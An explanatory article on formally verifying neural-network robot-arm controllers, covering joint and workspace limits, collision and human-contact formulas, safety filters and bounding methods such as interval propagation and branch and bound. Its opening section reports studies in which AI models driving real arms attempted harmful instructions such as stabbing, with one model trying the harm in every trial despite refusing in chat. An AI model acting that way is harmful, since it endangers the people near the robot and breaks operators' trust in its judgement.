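# Formal verification of learned robot-arm controllers: joint limits, workspace limits and collision avoidance

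## What a learned arm controller is and what it means to verify it

Formal verification of a learned robot-arm controller means proving mathematically that a neural network controlling the arm will keep it within stated limits. Usually the limits are that no joint hits its mechanical stop, the hand stays inside a permitted space, and no part of the arm hits a person, an object or the arm itself. For most of the history of industrial robotics, engineers wrote the motion program by hand and could check it line by line. They can't check a neural network this way, because its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set during training. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists familiar problems with these networks: they are hard to interpret, they perform poorly in situations unlike their training data, and small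 deliberate changes to the input can cause errors.

An operator also can't rely on the model's own judgement. *RoboHarm* (Sun, Machcha and colleagues, September 2026) tested three AI models controlling real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reported 22 explicit refusals across RoboHarm's 300 trials of hazardous instructions. Proofs about motion don't make up for poor judgement, because an arm can stab a doll, which was one of the tasks, with every joint inside its range. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026) used a small arm whose software already clamped out-of-bounds and too-fast motion, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra still attempted the harm in all 15 trials. A proved limit does bound where the arm can go, whatever the instruction and however badly the model judges it.

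### The arm and its commands

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by joints, usually six or seven of them. Each joint has a motor and a sensor that measures its angle. The arm's *configuration* is the list of all its joint angles at one moment, so the configuration of a seven-joint arm is seven numbers. *Forward kinematics* is the formula for calculating the positions of the links and the hand from those numbers.

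A flat arm with two joints shows how it works. Let the links be 0.4 m and 0.3 m long, let q₁ be the angle of the first link from the horizontal, and let q₂ be the angle of the second link relative to the first. The hand is then at

x = 0.4 cos q₁ + 0.3 cos(q₁ + q₂)
y = 0.4 sin q₁ + 0.3 sin(q₁ + q₂)

With q₁ = 30° and q₂ = 60°, the hand is at x = 0.35 m, y = 0.50 m. With both angles at zero, the arm stretches out flat and the hand is at x = 0.70 m. If there is a wall at x = 0.60 m, the hand collides with it, even though zero may be the exact middle of both joints' ranges. An engineer can check a joint limit directly on the configuration. A limit in space is harder to prove because it depends on the sines and cosines of the joint angles. The hand's workspace is the region it can reach, which here is a ring between 0.1 m and 0.7 m from the base if both joints turn freely. Operators often permit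 only part of it.

A controller can command such an arm by position, velocity or torque. A position command gives the target angle for each joint. A velocity command gives the speed at which each joint should turn, so the change in angle depends on how long the command stays in effect. At 0.5 radians per second (a radian is about 57 degrees), a joint moves 0.05 radians in a tenth of a second and 0.5 radians in a full second. A torque command sets the motor's turning force, and the resulting motion depends on the masses of the links, gravity, friction and anything the hand is holding. Proving something about torque commands therefore requires a good model of all of these. Learned controllers often avoid this problem. For tasks with sustained contact, such as fitting a peg into a hole or grinding a surface, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, found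 that learning-based methods mostly output references for position, force or stiffness instead of raw torques.

Some controllers command the pose of the hand (its position and orientation) and leave the joints to other software. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, had six models command gripper poses in 612 trials on a real two-armed robot, and had three of the six command joint angles in another 252 trials. With pose commands, a solver must find joint angles that produce the requested pose, and there may be several solutions or none. A proof about joint limits then has to cover the solver as well as the network.

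### The policies

The learned controller, which researchers call a *policy*, is a neural network that maps observations to motion commands. Policies vary greatly in size, and their size largely determines which proofs are practical.

The smallest learned controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, usually in simulation. For example, a policy for reaching towards a target might take 17 numbers as input (seven joint angles, seven joint velocities and the target's three coordinates), pass them through two layers of 64 units, and output seven joint velocities. Such a network has 5,767 adjustable numbers. If its units are of the common ReLU type, which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, a property that verification tools exploit.

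A diffusion policy instead starts from random numbers and refines them over a series of steps into a short sequence of future commands, called a *chunk*. A chunk of sixteen commands for seven joints contains 112 numbers and, at ten commands a second, lasts 1.6 seconds. Systems often carry out only part of a chunk before computing a new one, but until then the arm is moving based on an old observation. The same observation can also lead to different motions, depending on the random start, so a proof must either cover every possible start or give only a probabilistic guarantee.

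*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes vision-language-action models as controlling a robot directly from text and camera images. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, combines a network that interprets the scene and the instruction about 10 times a second with a diffusion network that produces motor commands about 120 times a second. The vision-language-action models in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) output only actions, so they cannot refuse anything. MolmoAct2, one of the three models in RoboHarm, was also a vision-language-action model, so 100 of the 300 trials could not have ended in a refusal in words.

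General-purpose models can now also control arms without any robot-specific training. In Grover's set-up, each call gave GPT-6 Astra two camera images of 640 × 480 pixels, the state of the joints and the written instruction. The model returned target joint angles and a note describing the scene and the reason for the movement. In colour, the two images alone contain more than 1.8 million numbers, compared with 17 for the small reaching policy.

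Verification research has concentrated on small networks. According to Manganaris and colleagues, many current tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks (networks in which data passes straight from input to output) built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLU. The strongest robot policies are diffusion models or transformers (the architecture behind language models), and work on verifying those has only begun.

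### From the policy to the motors

A policy sends its commands to a motion controller, conventional software that reads the joint sensors and adjusts the motor currents, typically several hundred to a thousand times a second. If the policy picks a new target every tenth of a second and the controller runs at 1,000 cycles a second, the controller fills in about a hundred intermediate targets per decision. The gap is wider with large models. Grover allowed each episode at most 40 calls to the model and 900 control steps, so an episode that used up both averaged 22.5 control steps per call.

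The robot's own protective functions operate below the motion controller and stop the arm when, for instance, a joint passes a set angle or speed. A *safety-rated function* is one that the manufacturer has built and certified to a stated reliability under a functional safety standard. It works the same way whether the commands come from a neural network or a hand-written program.

Readers of a claimed proof should check which of these layers it covers. The arm never follows its commands exactly, and the difference between the commanded and the actual motion is the *tracking error*. If a joint has its stop at 2.00 radians and the tracking error can reach 0.02, the joint can still hit its stop even if every commanded angle is proved to stay below 2.00. The proof has to show that every commanded angle stays below 1.98, and someone also has to justify the 0.02 bound on the tracking error.

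### What a proof adds to testing

Testing runs the policy on particular inputs and checks what happens. For the small reaching policy, trying every combination of just ten values for each of its 17 inputs would require 10¹⁷ tests. At a million tests a second, this would take about 3,200 years and still leave the inputs between those values untested. *Falsification* is a kind of testing that searches deliberately for an input that breaks the rule. It often finds bugs quickly, and it works on systems far too large for a proof. But failing to find such an input doesn't guarantee that none exists, because the search doesn't cover every input.

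A proof covers every input in a stated region, under a stated model. It doesn't cover fast joint speeds if the region includes only slow ones, or an arm carrying a 5 kg part if the model assumes an empty hand.

No computer can check infinitely many inputs one at a time, so many verifiers compute with whole sets. For a given input region, they compute an *over-approximation* of the outputs, which is a set that contains every output the network can produce on that region and perhaps some it cannot. Suppose the policy commands joint angles, the limit is 2.0 radians, and the true commands over some region run from 1.2 to 1.8. If the verifier computes a range of 1.0 to 1.9, it has proved that the commands stay within the limit, because the whole range is below 2.0. If it computes 0.9 to 2.1, the result is inconclusive, because the values above 2.0 could be real outputs or artefacts of the approximation.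 A violation would be certain only if the whole computed range lay above 2.0. The usual remedy for an inconclusive result is to split the input region into smaller pieces and compute again, since smaller pieces give tighter ranges.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a property proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every property that is true. Safety requires soundness, because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous policy, whereas an incomplete one wastes effort and sometimes rejects a good policy. Completeness can require a lot of computation, because the exact problem is NP-hard for ReLU networks and the worst-case running time of known methods grows exponentially with network size. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives figures for a related task, mapping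 all the inputs on which a network makes an unsafe choice. On a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, the exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method, PREMAP, mapped 90.8% of the same region in 12.8 seconds.

### Three things an engineer can verify

Calling a robot-arm controller "verified" is ambiguous, because the proof may cover a single decision by the network, the closed loop of policy and robot, or a filter placed around an unverified policy. An example with one joint shows the difference. The joint's stop is at 2.0 radians, and every 0.1 seconds the policy chooses a new velocity of at most 1 radian per second.

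A *one-step property* is a requirement on a single decision of the policy, for every input in a stated region. For example, it might require the commanded velocity to be zero or negative whenever the joint is between 1.9 and 2.0 radians, whatever the other inputs are. Marzari and colleagues define such a problem by the network f, the input region X, and the set Y of unsafe outputs. The property fails exactly when f(x) is in Y for some x in X. Verification requires no model of the arm, and existing tools for neural networks can check the property directly.

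The result covers each command separately and does not guarantee safe motion, because a real joint takes time to brake. If the joint could change speed instantly, it would stay within its limit. From below 1.9 it could advance at most 0.1 radians before the next decision, so it could not jump past 2.0, and once it was past 1.9 the policy would no longer push it forward. But a joint that slows at 5 radians per second squared travels another 0.1 radians while stopping from full speed. If it arrives just short of 2.0 at full speed, it ends up near 2.1, beyond its stop, even though every command obeyed the rule.

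A *closed-loop property* is a requirement on the whole motion that results when the policy and robot act on each other over time. In the safety version given by Marzari and colleagues, the system must stay outside the unsafe set at every later time, from every permitted starting state. To prove this, the verifier needs the network, the starting states, the unsafe states, the period the proof should cover, and a model of how the arm responds to commands, including how far the real arm may deviate from that model. Such a model includes the braking distance, so sound verification would have detected the overshoot. The proof is computationally demanding, and its over-approximations accumulate from step to step, so the computed set of possible states tends to grow the further ahead the proof reaches.

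Verification also requires a description of what the network observes in each state. This is simple for joint angles, apart from sensor noise. For cameras, it would require a formula covering every image that could arise in each state, under any lighting and with any object on the table, and nobody has such a formula. Its absence is a bigger obstacle to verifying image-based policies than the number of weights, and faster computers would not remove it.

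A **safety filter**, also called a shield, is a component between the policy and the robot that passes, changes or replaces each command so that the limits hold. An engineer can use one instead of proving anything about the policy. Suppose a joint is at 1.95 radians, 0.05 radians from its limit, and the policy commands full speed. The remaining distance must cover both the motion until the next decision and the braking after it. At 0.36 radians per second, these take about 0.036 and 0.013 radians, which just fits, so the filter lowers the command to that speed.

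This works only if the joint was not already moving too fast. If it is at 1.95 radians and moving at full speed, no command can prevent the overshoot. The filter has to step in earlier, and the proof must show that it always does. The proof does this by identifying an *invariant set*, a set of states that the arm never has to leave if it is suitably controlled. This requires a model of the arm with bounds on its errors, the limits, and a reliable measurement of the current state while the robot runs. Avoiding moving objects also requires an assumption about how fast they can approach. Clamps like those in Grover's set-up are simple safety filters, but they guarantee safety only if there is a proof that the clamped command is safe.

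The filter doesn't need the policy's weights, which is much of its appeal. It can work with a network of any size, even one retrained every week. Marzari and colleagues caution that such methods shift the burden of verification without removing it, because the model, the measurements and the filter's own computation now have to be right. But Grover reached GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI's online interface and had no weights to load into a verifier. An outside engineer who wants a proof for an arm like that one can only use the filter.

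## Writing joint, workspace and collision limits as formulas

A verifier works with inequalities, so an engineer has to translate a requirement such as "don't hit the table" into that form. The proof covers only what the inequalities describe. If they leave out the forearm, a controller can pass verification and still drive the forearm into the table.

### Joint limits

The simplest limits are intervals. Write q for a joint's angle, v for its speed, a for its acceleration, j for its jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and τ for the motor's torque. Then:

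qₘᵢₙ < q < qₘₐₓ
−vₘₐₓ < v < vₘₐₓ
−aₘₐₓ < a < aₘₐₓ
−jₘₐₓ < j < jₘₐₓ
−τₘₐₓ < τ < τₘₐₓ

Manufacturers publish numerical limits for their arms. The values below are for the Franka Research 3 (FR3), a seven-joint research arm, and come from Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*.

| Joint | Lowest angle (rad) | Highest angle (rad) | Top speed (rad/s) | Top torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
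| 1 | −2.9007 | 2.9007 | 2.62 | 87 |
| 2 | −1.8361 | 1.8361 | 2.62 | 87 |
| 3 | −2.9007 | 2.9007 | 2.62 | 87 |
| 4 | −3.0770 | −0.1169 | 2.62 | 87 |
| 5 | −2.8763 | 2.8763 | 5.26 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.4398 | 4.6216 | 4.18 | 12 |
| 7 | −3.0508 | 3.0508 | 5.26 | 12 |

Every joint also has an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s², a jerk limit of 5,000 rad/s³ and a torque-rate limit of 1,000 N·m/s. If a commanded motion breaks a position, speed, acceleration or jerk limit, the robot aborts it.

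Such numbers are easy to get wrong in a specification. Joints 4 and 6 can't reach zero, so a policy that outputs seven zeros as target angles commands an impossible configuration. If some other software converts a policy's scaled outputs, for instance between −1 and 1, to physical units, the formula has to include the conversion. Rounding can also cause errors. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) lists the range of joint 5 as ±165 degrees, which is 2.8798 radians, slightly more than the 2.8763 that the control interface accepts. A policy that provably stays within the datasheet's range could still trigger an abort.

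Many proof methods require each limit to be written as a function that is zero or positive when the limit holds. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) writes a joint's range as two such functions, q − qₘᵢₙ and qₘₐₓ − q, which give the distance from the joint position q to each end of the range.

### Room to brake

Because a moving joint needs room to brake, the formula for its limit has to include the distance it will still travel.

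Suppose a joint with an upper limit of 2.90 radians is turning towards that limit at 2 radians per second. It can brake at 10 radians per second squared, and the controller takes 0.01 seconds to react. During that reaction, the joint travels 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 radians. Braking to a stop then takes 2/10 = 0.2 seconds at an average speed of 1 radian per second, which adds 0.20 radians. The joint needs 0.22 radians in total to stop, so the controller must start reacting by the time the joint reaches 2.68 radians.

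For any speed v towards the upper limit, braking rate b and reaction time t, the requirement is

q + vt + v²/(2b) ≤ qₘₐₓ

and the lower limit has a mirror-image version. Angle and speed now share one limit. At 1 radian per second the same joint needs only 0.06 radians and can continue to 2.84, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

The reaction time is easy to underestimate. If the policy makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and nothing else checks the joint in between, t is at least 0.1 seconds, so the joint needs at least 0.40 radians to stop and braking must begin by 2.50 radians. The formula also assumes that the joint moves at a steady speed while the controller reacts. If the motor is still accelerating at 10 radians per second squared during the original reaction time of 0.01 seconds, the joint reaches 2.1 radians per second and needs about 0.24 radians to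 stop instead of 0.22.

Braking can also be weaker than planned. Zanolli and Del Prete (2023), in *Robust Satisfaction of Joint Position and Velocity Bounds in Discrete-Time Acceleration Control*, add a disturbance to the commanded acceleration, of at most w, to cover sensor noise, modelling errors and communication delays. In the worst case the joint brakes at only b − w, so the highest safe speed at angle q is

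v ≤ √(2(b − w)(qₘₐₓ − q))

If w is a third of b, the braking distance from 2 radians per second grows from 0.20 to 0.30 radians. This inequality, its mirror image for the opposite limit, and the intervals for angle and speed together describe all the states from which the joint can stay within its limits forever. These states form an invariant set.

The FR3's published speed limit has a similar form but leaves much more room. For joint 1 moving towards its upper stop, Franka Robotics gives

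v ≤ −0.6599 + √(2 × 6.0 × (2.9007 − q))

with a cap of 2.62 radians per second. By this formula the joint may move at 2 radians per second only below about 2.31 radians, which leaves 0.59 radians to the limit. The same page suggests a simpler rule, 2 radians per second anywhere between −2.3476 and 2.3476. But at 2.3476 the formula permits only 1.92, so a specification based on the simpler rule would allow some speeds that are slightly too high.

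### Workspace limits

A flat wall divides space into two *half-spaces*, and the arm has to stay in one of them. If n is an arrow of length 1 pointing straight into the wall, p is a point on the arm and d is the wall's distance from the origin, the limit is n·p ≤ d. For a wall at x = 0.60 m, this becomes x ≤ 0.60 m. A box is the overlap of six half-spaces.

The point p depends on the joint angles through forward kinematics, and the limit must hold for every link, not only the hand. For example, when the flat arm with links of 0.4 m and 0.3 m has q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 120°, the hand is at x = 0.25 m but the elbow is at x = 0.40 m. If there is a wall at x = 0.38 m, the hand is within the limit but the elbow is 0.02 m past it.

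Real links are thick, so engineers enclose them in simple shapes. A *capsule* is a cylinder with rounded ends, defined by a line segment from p₁ to p₂ and a radius r. It lies on the permitted side of a wall exactly when both of its ends do:

n·p₁(q) + r ≤ d
n·p₂(q) + r ≤ d

Eight capsules in a six-sided box therefore need at most 96 inequalities.

The FR3's published link dimensions are enough to write out p(q) for a real arm. With joints 1 and 3 at zero, the elbow's height above the base, in metres, is

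z = 0.333 + 0.316 cos q₂ − 0.0825 sin q₂

When joint 2 is at its upper limit, the centre of the elbow is only 0.17 m above the base. If the link has a radius of 0.06 m, it would hit a 0.15 m tall box standing there, even though every joint is within its range.

### Collisions as distances

Collision avoidance is a minimum distance between shapes. For a sphere of radius r around a point p on the arm, and a spherical obstacle of radius R centred at c, the clearance is

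‖p(q) − c‖ − r − R

where ‖p(q) − c‖ is the straight-line distance between the centres. The clearance must not fall below zero. For two capsules, the calculation uses the shortest distance between their centre segments. If the segments come within 0.15 m of each other and the radii are 0.06 m and 0.05 m, the clearance is 0.04 m. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, uses ellipsoids and looks for a flat plane between them. If such a plane exists, they don't overlap.

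Self-collision uses the same formula with two links of the same arm. Engineers leave out pairs of neighbouring links, which always touch at their joint. A chain of eight bodies has 28 pairs, of which 7 are neighbours, so 21 distances remain, plus eight for each obstacle. A filter can handle this many distances while the robot runs. In *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions*, Morton and Pavone (2025) enforced 168 safety conditions at once on a simulated arm, more than 1,000 times a second.

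The shapes must enclose the real links, including any cables and bolts that stick out, because otherwise the arm could collide with something while still satisfying the formulas. An oversized capsule rules out some space that the arm could safely use.

Some methods check points on the arm's surface instead. *VLPSA* (2026) notes that keeping a finite set of points clear does not guarantee that the surface between them is clear. A large enough buffer around the points provides that guarantee. For example, if every part of the surface is within 2 cm of a checked point, and every checked point stays more than 2 cm from every obstacle, the whole surface is clear. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* proves a theorem of this kind for collision avoidance.

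### Adding time

The formulas so far describe one moment. *Temporal logic* extends them to a whole motion with operators such as □ ("always"), ◇ ("eventually") and U ("until"). A basic specification for an arm is

□ (every joint is in its interval, and every clearance is at least zero)

This is a closed-loop property. A one-step property doesn't need the □. For policies that choose from a short list of moves, the one-step property can be that certain moves must not score highest.

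Small omissions are easy to miss in such formulas. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) combines obstacle distances, joint angles and joint speeds under one □ in an example formula. The formula requires each angle and speed to be below a maximum but sets no minimum. A joint turning backwards at 5 radians per second would satisfy the speed condition, since −5 is below any positive limit.

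*Signal temporal logic* adds a time window to each operator. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) uses it to require that a payload and the obstacles never collide between 0 and 5 seconds. A collision at 5.1 seconds wouldn't violate that formula, so the window has to be at least as long as the motion.

This logic also gives each motion a *robustness* value, which is positive if the motion satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For "always below 2.90 radians", the value is the smallest margin during the motion, so a joint that peaks at 2.85 scores 0.05. When a formula joins several limits with "and", its value is the smallest of the limits' individual values. If a formula mixes radians and metres, the sign is still meaningful, but the size is hard to interpret unless the engineer scales the parts first. A positive value covers only one motion, so a proof requires a positive lower bound over every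 possible motion.

For a recorded test, "always" means until the recording ends. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation policies, uses a version of temporal logic for such finite runs. Another benchmark, *MANIGUARD* (2026), doesn't count a violation against the policy if it existed before the policy touched anything. In a proof, the engineer rules out existing violations by choosing which starting states to allow. If one allowed state has a joint moving too fast to stop before its limit, the "always" formula is false and no verifier can prove it.

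Many formulas also apply only at separate time steps. If checks are 0.05 seconds apart, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 0.10 m between them, enough to pass through a thin post undetected. Zanolli and Del Prete's bounds hold at all times, including between steps, although the controller can change its command only at the steps.

### Limits near people

A fixed clearance doesn't protect people, because they move. Safety standards include two kinds of requirement for robots working near people. *Speed and separation monitoring* requires the robot to stop before a person can touch it. *Power and force limiting* allows contact, but its force, pressure or energy must stay below a threshold set for the body part touched.

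Bricher and Müller (2025), who tested deep-learning methods for locating people near a robot arm, give the standard formula for the separation distance:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

Here Sₕ is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, Sᵣ is how far the robot moves while it reacts, and Sₛ is its braking distance. C is an allowance for how far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z combines the errors in the measured positions of person and robot. If no sensor measures the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s, or 2.0 m/s at distances below 0.5 m.

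Suppose a robot's hand approaches a person at 1.0 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The robot travels 0.10 m while reacting and 0.15 m while braking. With C = 0.10 m and Z = 0.05 m, the separation distance is 1.04 m. The person's movement accounts for most of this distance, so a robot that reacts and stops quickly can work much closer to people.

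A more detailed version treats each link and body part separately. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, compute all the places H that a body part could occupy during a short interval, and all the places R that a link could occupy. For every link, body part and interval until the robot has stopped, H and R must not overlap. To allow gentle contact, they weaken this to

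H and R do not overlap, or T ≤ Tₗᵢₘ

where T is the link's kinetic energy in the contact and Tₗᵢₘ is the limit for that body part. As Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, point out, separation monitoring is the same formula with Tₗᵢₘ = 0.

For blunt contact, Thumm and colleagues limit kinetic energy to 1.6 joules for the chest, 0.49 for the hand and 0.11 for the face. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so with the effective mass of 4.26 kg at the contact point in one of their experiments, these limits correspond to about 0.87, 0.48 and 0.23 m/s. If the arm can press a body part against a table with a sharp edge, the limit falls to 0.02 joules, or about 0.10 m/s. These figures help explain why they reject the common rule that any contact below 0.25 m/s is safe. At that speed, the same effective mass has 0.13 joules of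 kinetic energy, which exceeds the limit for the face.

A person can tolerate more contact energy if they can move away. For a sharp edge against the hand, the limit is 0.375 joules if the hand is free and 0.02 joules if the robot can clamp it. The specification must therefore either include a condition for clamping or assume clamping everywhere. An energy limit Tₗᵢₘ converts to a force limit F = √(2KTₗᵢₘ), where K is the stiffness of the body part. All these limits assume that the person doesn't move into a harmful contact, since T includes only the robot's motion.

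### How specifications go wrong

A common mistake is to constrain only the hand. Zhang and colleagues' survey describes workspace filters mainly as a way to confine the end-effector, meaning the hand or tool. But a robot can reach correctly for a dish and knock over a glass with its forearm. In Agarwal's simulations with objects that the robot should leave alone, most of them moving, an unfiltered vision-language-action policy completed 62.93% of episodes and disturbed the object in 65.62%. A filter that tracked the object and guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm reduced collisions to 27.27%. In separate comparisons, guarding the arm links gave more protection than guarding the hand alone. The filter still has no constraint on the elbow or upper arm, so either could hit the object while all of the filter's formulas hold.

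Engineers also forget to account for what the robot is carrying. A 0.30 m rod in the gripper can be far inside a wall while the gripper itself is still clear. The formula for the last link should therefore enclose the load, and *SafeDiSTL* names the payload. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* likewise includes tools and loads among the parts that need their own separation distance. ISO (2025), the international standards body, counts workpieces as part of the robot application in its standard for industrial robots. Its contrast between a small hot metal bolt and a large box of paper tissues illustrates that size alone doesn't determine the danger.

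The load changes the other formulas too. The FR3 can carry 3 kg, which adds about 0.35 joules to a contact at 0.48 m/s and can lengthen the braking distance. If the robot picks up a knife, the limits for blunt contact no longer apply.

A joint's angle and acceleration limits can also contradict each other. Zanolli and Del Prete describe a simple rule that allows any acceleration keeping the angle and speed within their limits at the next step. For the joint with the 2.90 limit, moving at 2 radians per second with steps of 0.01 seconds, the rule has no effect until about 0.02 radians before the limit. At 2.885 radians, it requires braking at 100 radians per second squared, but the joint can brake at only 10, so no command satisfies both limits. The braking inequality prevents this because it takes effect 0.2 radians before the limit.

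Morton and Pavone warn that large sets of constraints sometimes conflict in this way. They let the filter violate a constraint at a high penalty, which usually works but removes the guarantee. When Agarwal's constraints conflict, the filter carries out the policy's command unchanged. A specification should therefore state what the arm does when no command meets every limit.

If a one-step property's input region is empty, no input can violate the property, so a verifier could report it as proved for any network. The region will be empty if someone swaps the lower and upper limits when describing it. Checking that a few ordinary configurations lie inside the region catches this error.

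Finally, a robot can meet its safety limits by standing still. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish *safety* formulas, such as "never enter the occupied room", from *guarantee* formulas, such as "eventually visit the break room". An arm needs both kinds:

□ (all limits hold) and ◇ (the hand reaches its target)

Very cautious safety rules can leave an arm nearly motionless. Thumm and colleagues simulated an arm alongside recordings of people working in its space. A rule that stopped the arm whenever any part of a person's body came within 1.17 m of the arm's base let it cover only 6.8% of its planned motion on average. Their energy-based method reached 92.6%, and both were provably safe under the same assumptions. Römer and colleagues tested a filter that steers the arm away from a moving object and rated it safe, but the policy then completed only 4% of its tasks on average, compared with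 91% without any safety mechanism. Agarwal reports "safe-success", the share of episodes in which the robot finishes the task without a collision, so an arm that never moves scores zero. In Agarwal's tests, adding a filter raised safe-success from 29.35% to 50.43%.

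## Bounding what the network can output

Once an engineer has written a limit as an inequality, the one-step property is the easiest version to prove, because it involves only the network.

### The one-step check

The small reaching policy, which has 17 inputs, must not push joint 1 further towards its stop when the joint is between 1.9 and 2.0 radians.

The engineer first chooses the input region, usually a *box*, which sets a minimum and maximum for each input. Here the angle of joint 1 ranges from 1.9 to 2.0 radians. Each of the other six joint angles, seven joint velocities and three target coordinates spans its full operating range.

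The forbidden outputs are all positive velocities for joint 1. Many tools read them from a file in VNN-LIB, a standard language for such properties, and read the network from an ONNX file. The VNN-LIB file describes a violation rather than the rule, so "unsat" means that no violation exists and the policy passes, while "sat" means that the verifier found one. If an engineer writes the rule into the file by mistake, the verifier will report a "counterexample" for a policy that obeys the rule everywhere.

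The engineer then runs the verifier. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the two most recent verification competitions. The tool first looks for a violation. It takes many inputs from the box, repeatedly nudges each one to bring the output closer to the forbidden set, and moves any input that leaves the box back inside. If this finds no violation, the tool computes bounds on the output over the whole box. If those bounds don't settle the question, it splits the box and tries again until it has an answer or runs out of time.

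There are three possible answers:

- **Proved.** No input in the box produces a forbidden output.
- **Counterexample.** The verifier returns an input that breaks the rule, and the engineer can run the network on it to confirm. Sometimes it is a state the arm can't be in, such as one with the forearm inside the base. The engineer may then remove such states from the region, but only if something else guarantees that the arm stays out of them.
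- **Timeout.** The property could be true or false. The engineer has to treat it as unproved, and can allow more time, divide the region into separate checks or try another tool.

### Interval propagation

The simplest way to bound the output is to push a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Each unit in a ReLU network first computes a weighted sum of its inputs. To get the lowest possible sum, the verifier takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The highest possible sum uses the opposite ends. ReLU then raises any negative end of the range to zero.

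A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is small enough to check by hand:

d = ReLU(x + t) − ReLU(x − t)

Let x lie between 0.5 and 1 and t between 0 and 1. Suppose d is a joint velocity, and the rule is that it must never be below −0.1. The calculation goes as follows:

- x + t lies in [0.5, 2], and ReLU leaves this range unchanged.
- x − t lies in [−0.5, 1], and ReLU turns this into [0, 1].
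- d therefore lies in [0.5 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−0.5, 2].

This range doesn't prove the rule, because it extends below −0.1. But the true range of d is [0, 2]. Since t is never negative, x + t is never smaller than x − t, so d can't be negative. The false value of −0.5 comes from using x = 0.5 in one unit and x = 1 in the other, which can happen because intervals don't record that both units receive the same x.

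Splitting the box at t = 0.5 lets us prove d ≥ −0.1 on the upper half. When t is between 0.5 and 1, x + t is in [1, 2] and x − t is in [−0.5, 0.5], so d is in [0.5, 2]. On the lower half, where t is between 0 and 0.5, the computed range for d is [−0.5, 1.5], which neither proves nor rules out d ≥ −0.1.

Splitting t further cannot prove the rule. However small the piece next to t = 0, the bound still allows x to be 0.5 in one unit and 1 in the other, so the lower bound there stays at −0.5. The verifier has to split x into pieces at most 0.1 wide. Halving x three times gives eight pieces of width 0.0625, each with a lower bound of −0.0625 or better, which proves the rule.

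In larger networks, these errors build up from layer to layer. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) measured how loose the bounds were from Neurify, a verifier that uses a refined form of interval analysis. In ten million samples from one whole input region, the network's output varied by about 0.0091. Neurify's range for the same region was 11, about 1,200 times as wide. It needed much smaller regions to give useful bounds.

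### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each value depends on the inputs. The verifier bounds each unit between two straight lines instead of two numbers. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between ℓ and u, there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the output always equals z.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the output lies between αz and u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

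Only units of the third kind, called *unstable*, introduce error. The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its line until only the network's inputs remain. Li and colleagues compare the computing time to that of a gradient, which is quick enough to compute many thousands of times. α,β-CROWN also adjusts the values of α to tighten the bounds.

In the example, x + t is always positive, so the first unit is exact. The other unit has ℓ = −0.5 and u = 1, so its output is at most ⅔(x − t) + ⅓. Subtracting this from x + t gives

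d ≥ ⅓x + (5/3)t − ⅓

The right-hand side is smallest at x = 0.5 and t = 0, where it is about −0.17. This lower bound is much tighter than −0.5, but it still doesn't prove d ≥ −0.1.

Linear relaxation now proves the rule with one split, using two boxes instead of the nine needed with intervals. On the lower half, t is at most 0.5 and x is at least 0.5, so x − t is never negative and the relaxation is exact for both units. The x terms cancel, leaving d = 2t, which lies between 0 and 1. On the upper half, the linear bound is 0.75.

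Linear bounds also help with policies that score a list of possible moves and pick the highest. For these policies, the rule to verify is usually that one score stays below another. Suppose the scores are s and s + 0.5, with s between 0 and 1. Their ranges, [0, 1] and [0.5, 1.5], overlap, so the ranges alone don't show which score is lower. If the engineer adds a final layer that subtracts the first score from the second, the linear bound on the difference is exactly 0.5. Corsi and colleagues handled such overlaps by splitting the input region until the ranges separated.

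### Branch and bound

Splitting and bounding together form an algorithm called *branch and bound*. The verifier keeps a list of boxes for which it hasn't yet proved the rule, starting with the whole region. It computes bounds for each box, removes the boxes whose bounds satisfy the rule, and cuts each remaining box in two. It stops when the list is empty, when it finds a counterexample or when it runs out of time.

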